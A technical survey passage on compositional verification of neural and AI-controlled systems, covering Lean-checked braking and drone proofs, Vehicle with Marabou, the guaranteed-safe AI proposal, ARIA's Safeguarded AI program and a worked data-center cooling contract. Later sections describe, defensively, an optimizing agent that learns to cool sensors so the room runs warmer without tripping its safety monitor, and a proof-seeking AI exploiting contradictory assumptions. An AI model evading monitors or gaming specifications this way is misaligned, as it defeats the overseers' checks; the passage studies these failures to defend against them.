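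The main example is an emergency braking system that has to keep a car more than 5 meters behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three values. The radar's value is guaranteed to be within 0.1 meters of the true distance if the car in front is at least 1.8 meters wide, and the laser's value is if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three values are accurate to within 0.1 meters, so the middle value is too, whatever the camera measures. Both conditions hold in about 35% of the simulated scenes, so only the other 65% need testing.

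| Claim | Evidence | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and laser are accurate in their rated conditions | Assumed | 100% |
| The filter returns the middle of the three values | Lean proof | 100% |
| The measured distance is accurate in all other conditions | Simulation | 93.34% |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumed | 100% |
| The controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Lean proof | 100% |
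| Full braking slows the car as expected | Assumed | 99% |
| Together, these claims keep the car at a safe distance | Lean proof | 100% |

Combining the tested scenes with those covered by the sensor guarantees gives a lower bound of 95.59% for perception. This step does not assume independence, because every scene belongs to exactly one of the two groups. Subtracting 1 percentage point for the brakes leaves 94.59% for the whole system. Testing perception in all conditions for the same eight hours, with the same assumption about the brakes, gave 91.55%. Both results have 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues obtain this confidence by multiplying two levels of 99.9%, which assumes independent evidence, but adding the two 0.1% chances of error would give practically the same figure without that assumption.

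However, the published test counts are inconsistent. When Vin and colleagues tested all conditions, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. In the analysis that used the sensor guarantees, it failed in 197 of 3,643 runs outside the rated conditions, or 5.4%. If perception never fails inside those conditions, the rate for all conditions should be about 3.6%. The difference between 6.1% and 3.6% is too large to be chance. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violated the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two analyses did not sample the same mix of scenes.

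If the sensors did not meet their guarantees, the 94.59% limit is not valid for the simulated car. If the scenes differed, most of the improvement may come from that difference. With a failure rate of 3.6%, testing all conditions would have given a limit of about 94.4%, only 0.2 percentage points below the combined result.

The other example is a drone that must stay at least a meter from a wall and the ground in wind, and move closer when it is far away. Its satellite navigation, visual tracking and response to commands each have a guarantee for certain conditions. All three guarantees apply in 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the combined analysis gave a lower limit of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9% confidence.

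The drone never failed in any test, so these limits depend only on the number of scenes, n. At this confidence, the lower limit is about 1 − 6.9/n. Whole-system testing covered 1,752 scenes. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 and counted another 1,980 as safe because of the proof, 3,718 in total. It therefore gives more evidence for the same amount of simulation, as long as the assumed guarantees are true.

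Neither example contains a real neural network. The braking system's "camera" is the true distance with random noise added, and the drone's sensors are modeled similarly. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They took a long time to write the braking proofs by hand, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so the conclusions do not depend on trusting the AI.

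### Joining network solvers to theorem provers

If a network's inputs are a few meaningful numbers, a specialized solver can prove a property for every input in a given range. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the safety proof for such a system into two statements:

ψ(N),

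ψ(f) → Φ(f) for every function f.

Here N is the network, ψ is a property of the network alone, and Φ(f) means the whole system is safe with f as its controller. A network solver proves the first statement, and a theorem prover checks a proof of the second.

Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already used this approach with KeYmaera X, but combined the two results by hand. No program checked that the solver had proved the same property that the theorem prover assumed. A mismatch in units or in the order of the inputs could have invalidated the combined proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning of the data.

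Daggitt and colleagues close this gap with Vehicle, a language in which the user writes ψ once. Vehicle translates ψ into queries for the solver Marabou and into definitions for the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. It can also use ψ to train the network.

They demonstrate the method in all four provers with a car in a crosswind. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1 and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s⁻, and its output c is added to the car's sideways velocity. Marabou checks that

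|c + 2s − s⁻| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

This condition keeps the car on the road forever. Write c as −2s + s⁻ + d, where |d| < 1.25. Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the earlier positions and velocities. The next position is then

(change in wind) − 2(current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + d,

which is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 in size. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, the range that Marabou checked, and the argument can be repeated for every later step.

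The larger example, in Rocq, is a device that repeatedly gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. The network chooses each dose from the drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The drug level must never exceed a safe limit, at any time and after any number of doses. In the model, the level from one dose rises to a peak and then falls. If each dose has peaked before the next one, the contribution of all earlier doses can only fall from then on. It is therefore enough for the network to satisfy

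(current concentration) + (peak from the new dose) ≤ (safe limit).

Marabou verified this property for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Rocq checked a proof of about 1,200 lines that the network keeps the drug level safe. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. The proof uses no estimated probabilities, but it assumes a simple model of how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. It also rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would count as safe.

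The theorem provers accept Marabou's result as an axiom or a stated assumption without checking it, so a mistake in Marabou or Vehicle could still lead to a false conclusion. Imandra has a verified checker that can import proofs from solvers such as Marabou, but Daggitt and colleagues leave connecting such checkers to Vehicle for future work. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can already confirm that the network file is the one Marabou verified.

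These networks have two and five inputs, while a TaxiNet image contains 216,000 numbers. The crosswind proof also relies on a perception contract, which assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.25. If a camera and a second network supplied the position, someone would have to justify that limit separately. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images for each position. A proof then holds for the real camera only if the model covers the images that the camera produces.

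## Whether a modular world model could be verified piece by piece

A world model is a mathematical or learned model that predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Some AI safety researchers want to prove, relative to such a model, that an AI system's actions are safe. A detailed model of a large environment has too many variables for a single proof, so the plan depends on reducing the model, splitting it into components with contracts, or both.

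Piece-by-piece verification looks realistic for physical systems whose connections engineers can list and limit. It gets much harder when the environment includes people, markets and other software agents, because assumptions about them that are narrow enough to support a useful proof are hard to defend.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system, or a single output, against both and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to judge what the system does.

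The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. A model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics ranks higher still. One system can mix these kinds, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of social behavior.

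For people, they suggest nondeterminism: a set of possible behaviors without probabilities, which the proof treats like the disturbances in earlier sections.

The model may still be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far, a proof over n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε = 0.001 and the agent acts every five minutes, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days. A 99.9% guarantee for a whole year would require an ε of about one in 100 million.

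Critics object that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is not fully convincing, because a dangerous plan has to work only once and whoever makes it can choose steps that are easy to predict, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every action the system might propose. They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

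To keep the proofs manageable, they recommend splitting the main proof into proofs about components. Many AI components have no formal specification, so they point to work by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues on automatically inferring both the components and the contracts between them.

### ARIA's common foundation

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI program to develop tools for this approach. The program's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI can be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

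The program changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected. Funding a separate team to train specialized models no longer seemed worthwhile, because general models would gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The program instead extended its mathematical tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and multi-agent systems.

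The second version of the plan appeared in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from machine learning to the tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now seems less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Power grids, transport and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature.

The part most relevant to modular verification is the search for a common foundation for hybrid, compositional models. Differential equations, Markov processes and hybrid automata each have their own language today. Ammann wants one formal system in which people and AI agents can write and combine all of them, with support for both probabilities and uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown. The program also includes plans for a library of composability results, which would state when properties of components carry over to the whole. The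 reading list includes Capucci and Myers, whose rule for adding Lyapunov functions is an example of what the library might contain.

A common language would let a thermal model and a job scheduler appear in the same proof, but whether their contracts are compatible would still depend on how strongly the two are coupled. The program runs until the end of 2027, and the plan describes goals rather than finished tools.

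### Splitting a world model into smaller machines

If a world model already exists as a single block, someone has to find the components. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, two of whom had ARIA funding, study when this is possible. They describe a world model as a transducer, a machine with a memory. At each step it receives an input x, such as an action, and produces an output y, such as an observation. If the memory is r, the probability of producing y and moving to the memory r′ is

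Pr(y, r′ | x, r).

The paper's simplest example is an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a grid. One transducer tracks the horizontal position, another tracks the vertical position, and a third computes a reward from the two. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a single transducer would need 10,000 memory states to track the position, but the two position transducers need only 100 each.

This saving does not always carry over to safety proofs. Suppose the agent must never enter the square in column 50 and row 50. Neither position machine alone can express this rule. Contracts that only limit each coordinate to a set of values have to exclude all of column 50 or all of row 50.

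Boyd and colleagues find components using a measure called intransducibility. It is zero for a group of outputs and memories if the past gives no information about the group's future beyond what the current memory and the coming inputs give. The algorithm repeatedly looks for the smallest group that passes this test and separates it from the rest.

A Mars rover illustrates how a world model can be split into modules. Navigation separates first, because the camera images depend only on the motor commands and the rover's position. Battery and temperature form a single module, because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater depends on the battery. The weather forms another module, which the rover's commands do not affect.

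Even the first separation, which treats navigation as its own module, holds only as long as the battery never runs out. A real rover with an empty battery stops moving, so its camera images then depend on the battery too. A safety proof would have to state the assumption that the battery never runs out and prove it from the battery's contract.

The method applies only to networks without feedback, in which no module's output returns to it through other modules and past outputs do not influence later inputs. Most control systems have feedback. Boyd and colleagues have a second test, for models with hidden memory, which checks whether past outputs are related to future inputs once the past inputs are known. In records from a working cooling system they are related, because the controller increases the cooling after a hot reading. The test would therefore reject an ordinary thermal module unless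 someone had recorded how the room responds to cooling commands chosen independently of its temperature.

The test for separation is also exact, so even a very weak coupling makes it fail. Assume-guarantee reasoning only needs a limit on the coupling. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can be intractable to compute and that they have not yet tried the method on trained world models.

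### Reduced models as world models

Ghosh (2026) argues in *Reduced-Order Models* that engineers were building world models long before the current learned ones. It is a position paper without new experiments, and some entries in its reference list are still placeholders. A learned world model has an encoder, a decoder, and a rule for how actions change the encoded numbers. In a model based on proper orthogonal decomposition, projecting onto the kept directions is the encoder, the reduced equations are the rule, and recombining those directions is the decoder.

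Ghosh's main example is a data center from the early 2010s. Researchers measured its air temperature at about 100 points and summarized the readings in ten or fewer numbers. The reduced model predicted how the temperature would respond to new air conditioner settings, and a program used these predictions to choose the settings. This cut the energy used for cooling by tens of percent.

The model also provided an error estimate for each prediction before anyone acted on it. The uncertainty was a few percent for conditions between those already measured. Outside that range it was about 10%, and predictions were reliable only for some tens of seconds. Ghosh considers these advance estimates the main advantage over learned world models, whose failures usually cannot be predicted from the models themselves.

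"Certified" is too strong a word for some of these figures. Ghosh reports that the largest local errors exceeded the 10% figure, so it did not bound the error at every point in the room, and a server can overheat at a single point. The uncertainty of a few percent held with high confidence, but not for every possible input. Researchers also had to calibrate the model by experiment in that building, and Ghosh notes that no part of the method transfers to another building unless they repeat the calibration there.

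Ghosh proposes combining the two kinds of model. A learned model, which can represent the sharp moving fronts that fixed directions handle poorly, would generate actions, and a verified reduced model would accept or reject each one. This makes sense if the reduced model rejects any action outside its valid range and has a sound error bound for every action it accepts.

### Contracts for a data center's cooling

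A small invented example shows what modular verification could look like here. An AI agent sets the cooling of one room of servers, and the air must never exceed 32 degrees Celsius. Let T be the air temperature, q the heat from the servers in kilowatts and c the heat that the cooling removes. With time in seconds,

T′ = (q − c)/10,000.

At full load the servers release 1,000 kilowatts of heat. Without cooling, the room then warms by 0.1 degrees a second, going from 24 to 32 degrees in 80 seconds. The room has four cooling units, each of which can remove 400 kilowatts of heat using 100 kilowatts of electricity. The contracts are as follows.

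| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | The servers release at most 1,000 kW, and at least three cooling units work and have power | The air stays at or below 32 degrees |
| Power | Total demand is at most 1,500 kW | The cooling units have power |
| Workload | The air stays at or below 34 degrees | The servers release at most 1,000 kW |

The power contract's assumption holds because the servers and all four cooling units together use at most 1,400 kilowatts. The workload contract depends on the temperature because server fans run faster in warm air. If the servers release at most 950 kilowatts of heat at 24 degrees and 5 more for each degree above that, they cannot reach 1,000 kilowatts below 34 degrees.

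The heat contract needs a backup controller. A simple monitor reads the temperature every five seconds, with an error of at most half a degree. If it reads 29 degrees or higher, the monitor takes over from the agent and switches to full cooling, which may take 20 seconds to start.

At the last reading below 29, the true temperature was below 29.5. It can rise by half a degree before the next reading and by another 2 degrees before the cooling starts, so it reaches at most 32. From then on, three units remove 1,200 kilowatts, which is more than the servers release, so the room cools. The proof holds whatever the agent does, so it doesn't have to include a model of the agent.

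The reasoning is circular, since the heat contract relies on the workload contract, which relies on the temperature. It is still sound because the temperature cannot jump and there is a 2-degree margin between the guaranteed 32 degrees and the assumed 34.

Model reduction is needed because a single temperature cannot describe a whole room. If the air at some server can be up to e degrees hotter than the estimate, the monitor has to switch to the backup at 29 − e degrees. An error of 2 degrees lowers the threshold to 27, so the backup takes over more often and the agent saves less energy. The proof only needs predictions for the 25 seconds until full cooling starts, so a reduced model that is reliable for tens of seconds could be enough, provided its error bound holds at every server.

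### Adding operators, markets and other agents

The model can treat a human operator as someone who may press any button at any time. Changing the target temperature is harmless because the monitor overrides it. But switching off two cooling units is unsafe, because the remaining two remove only 800 kilowatts and the room warms by 1.2 degrees a minute at full load. An interlock that blocks switching off a second unit would stop operators from violating the assumption, but a unit could still break down while another is off for maintenance. The engineer could also lower the servers' power limit whenever a unit is off.

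Electricity prices affect what the agent wants to do, but the heat contract holds at any price. A contract that limits the electricity bill would be much harder to defend. Suppose many data centers have agents that move work to other hours when the price changes, and that each agent's reaction shifts the next price by 2% of the original change in the opposite direction. With N such agents, the deviation p of the price from its normal level follows

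pₖ₊₁ = −0.02N pₖ + wₖ,

where w stands for outside shocks of size at most 1. With 40 agents, the deviation can approach 5. With 50 or more, it has no limit. The opposite sign does not help, because each reaction comes one step late and shocks that alternate in sign keep adding to the swing.

In this case, feedback is too strong for any useful contract. No limit exists for 50 agents, so a better proof method couldn't find one. The owners could create a limit by restricting how much work each agent may move in an hour, but a single company can enforce that only for its own agents and doesn't control how many others there are.

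Other software agents can also send work to the servers, but a power limit in the hardware keeps the heat below 1,000 kilowatts no matter which agent sends the work. An agent that can change the limit or the monitor's software is still a problem.

| Assumption | What could break it | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| The servers release at most 1,000 kW | New jobs from customers or other agents | Power limit in the hardware |
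| Three cooling units work | Maintenance, operator errors, breakdowns | Interlock and a spare unit; several breakdowns at once remain possible |
| The grid supplies enough power | Storms, disconnection by the utility | Batteries and generators, for a limited time |
| The electricity price stays in a range | Weather, other buyers' agents | None that one company can enforce |
| No agent changes the monitor or the power limit | Shared accounts, stolen passwords, software updates | Strict separation, if the list of access routes is complete |

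The assumptions that physics or hardware can enforce are the easiest to defend. The safety proof works here mainly because it avoids the others.

### Interactions that nobody listed

A contract covers only the interfaces that someone has included. Suppose the building's fire system stops all fans when it detects smoke. It meets its own contract, but the cooling units can no longer cool the room. The assumption that three units work was false, so the assume-guarantee rule itself has not failed. The mistake was to prove that assumption from a model that left out the fire system.

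Such omissions are easy to make. Dalrymple and colleagues briefly outline a world model for an AI system that allocates computing work in a data center. The outline includes customers, computing resources and secure hardware, but not heat. A system that put all the heaviest jobs on one row of servers could overheat that row without violating anything in such a model.

In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011) writes that regulators examine complete systems because the safety of a component depends on what surrounds it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies only airplanes and engines. Rushby distinguishes interactions through an unexpected route from unexpected behavior along a known route.

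Partitioning is the remedy for unexpected routes. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, and a small, carefully verified program prevents each function from writing to another's memory or using up its processor time. Its configuration specifies which functions may communicate. In the data center, the same approach could keep other agents away from the monitor. Partitioning works well for computers and networks, but nothing comparable can stop heat or smoke from spreading, or people from talking to each other.

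For known routes, one remedy is to have a program search for missing assumptions. In Rushby's example, a distributor is meant to send the same input to two identical processors, and a checker raises an alarm if their results differ. The search found several ways the pair could give a wrong result without an alarm. In one, both processors work correctly, but the distributor sends each a different wrong input and the two results happen to agree. This can happen even if the distributor is only a solder joint, because one processor may read a weak voltage as a 1 and the other as a 0.

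Comparing the inputs as well as the results removes this failure. It does not help if both processors receive the same wrong input, so the verification must still assume that this does not happen. The search could find both cases only because Rushby's model allowed the distributor to fail instead of treating it as a perfect wire.

Components can all meet their contracts and still cause harm that none of the contracts cover. Suppose 50 server rooms in one district run warm to save energy, and a heat wave triggers all their backup controllers at once. Full cooling uses 400 kilowatts of electricity per room instead of the usual 250, so demand jumps by 7.5 megawatts. If this overloads the local grid, homes and hospitals lose power. The safety systems caused the jump in demand, and no room's contract covers the homes or hospitals. A modular proof can't address this until someone writes a specification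 for the whole district.

### Agents that exploit errors in the model

An agent that searches for the best plan may find the states where the model is wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot discovers a shortcut that the model predicts is safe, but the model's training data did not include the forklifts there. The verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data.

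Small error rates matter much more when an agent searches through many plans. Suppose a model's temperature predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of half a degree, and a checker accepts every plan with a predicted peak of at most 32 degrees. A plan that would actually heat the room to 33 degrees passes only 2.3% of the time. But if an agent considers 10,000 such plans, about 230 pass. If warmer rooms use less energy, the agent has a reason to prefer these plans.

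A bound that holds for every input does not have this problem, because there are no exceptions for a search to find. This is an important advantage of the worst-case bounds in earlier sections over average errors and statistical guarantees. The (1 − ε)ⁿ formula has the same weakness as the checker if engineers measured ε under a different controller.

The search may then find conditions where the assumptions behind the bound fail. In the cooling example, one assumption is that the monitor's readings are within half a degree of the true temperature. Engineers may have confirmed this with ordinary fan settings. But if the agent also controls the fans, it may learn that blowing cold air at the sensors lets the room run warmer without triggering the monitor. It could learn this by ordinary trial and error, without understanding the monitor.

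Possible remedies are to place sensors where the agent's fans cannot cool them separately, or to allow only fan settings for which the error limit has been tested. Both restrict the agent and probably reduce the savings. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications, in which a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes it.

### Monitoring the assumptions

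If nobody can prove an assumption in advance, a monitor can check it during operation. Ammann includes such a monitor in ARIA's plan. It compares new observations with the mathematical model, and a backup controller may be available. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a system must also work out what a detected change means for safety, as when a self-driving car notices fog. Current world models mostly predict what will happen and leave the assumptions and operating limits outside the model.

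Contracts can provide that link because each assumption belongs to a particular guarantee. If a cooling unit fails, the heat contract shows which guarantee is at risk and how much heat the remaining units can remove.

The tool ContrAgent, from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), applies monitoring to software agents by checking contracts against the sequence of tools an agent uses. If the assumption has permanently failed, the contract counts as satisfied, because the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee. If the guarantee has permanently failed and the assumption has not, the agent has violated the contract. Otherwise the contract remains active.

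This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not check safety. The room can still overheat after a broken assumption releases the agent from its contract, so the broken assumption itself has to trigger the backup. Liveness guarantees leave another gap, because an agent that only has to respond "eventually" can never violate that duty during the run.

Monitoring also needs enough time and a safe alternative. The server room has both, because it takes over a minute to overheat and full cooling is always acceptable. An agent that sends messages or transfers money may do irreversible harm in one step, so a monitor has to predict the effects of a harmful action and block it beforehand. Rushby adds that monitors often just turn a malfunction into a loss of function. Shutting down the servers protects the equipment, but a hospital may depend on them.

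Another option is to prove less. The cooling proof covers only the temperature, not efficiency, cost or the agent's intentions. A contract can also be probabilistic, as in the work of Vin and colleagues. But a run satisfies the contract whenever the assumption fails. Suppose the assumption holds in only 10% of runs and the guarantee fails in 5% of those. The contract is then satisfied in 99.5% of runs, although the assumption fails in most of them. A useful claim therefore also has to include how often the assumption holds.

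Restricting the domain helps more than either of these. Engineers can list what a cooling agent may do, and they know the physics well enough to choose a safe fallback. For a general assistant, Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Contracts for the people who receive the advice would have to allow almost any reaction.

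### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems now produce difficult machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the work of modular verification. Ammann mentions a US military research program that produced verified software for real vehicles, including a helicopter with a pilot on board. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers, but the effort needed to prove such systems correct has grown steeply with their size. AI can take over work like the manual steps in the KeYmaera X examples and the handwritten braking proofs from the previous section. It could also redo a proof whenever a component changes.

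The search for contracts should become easier too. Invariants, Lyapunov functions and simulation functions are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding a matrix that bounds a reduced linear model's error takes time proportional to n⁶. Checking a candidate matrix takes time proportional to roughly n³. An AI system can guess a matrix by any method, and a small trusted program can check it.

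When feedback is strong, a better search could find an energy contract where a range contract fails, but no search will help if the real system has no limit, as with 50 trading agents. A better search also cannot tighten an error bound that is already exact. If a reduced model can be wrong by as much as 2 degrees, the monitor has to allow for 2 degrees.

Proofs that take less work still do not show that the model matches the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a spending limit. A proof can establish that every recorded payment stays within the budget, but not that the service charged no additional fees. In the server room, no proof can establish that the sensors are accurate or that the fire system is the only thing that can stop the fans. Checking these assumptions takes measurements, inspections and people who know the building.

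AI can help look for gaps, for example by suggesting missing connections or unusual cases for engineers to examine. Ammann expects that, as proofs become more plentiful, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them.

Automation also makes contradictory assumptions more dangerous. If one contract assumes that the cooling units always use 400 kilowatts and another assumes that they never use more than 300, no run satisfies both, so the claim that every run satisfying the assumptions is safe is true but worthless. A proof checker will still accept it, and an AI system rewarded for finished proofs may well find the contradiction before the engineers do. A simple safeguard is to require at least one realistic run that satisfies all the assumptions at once.
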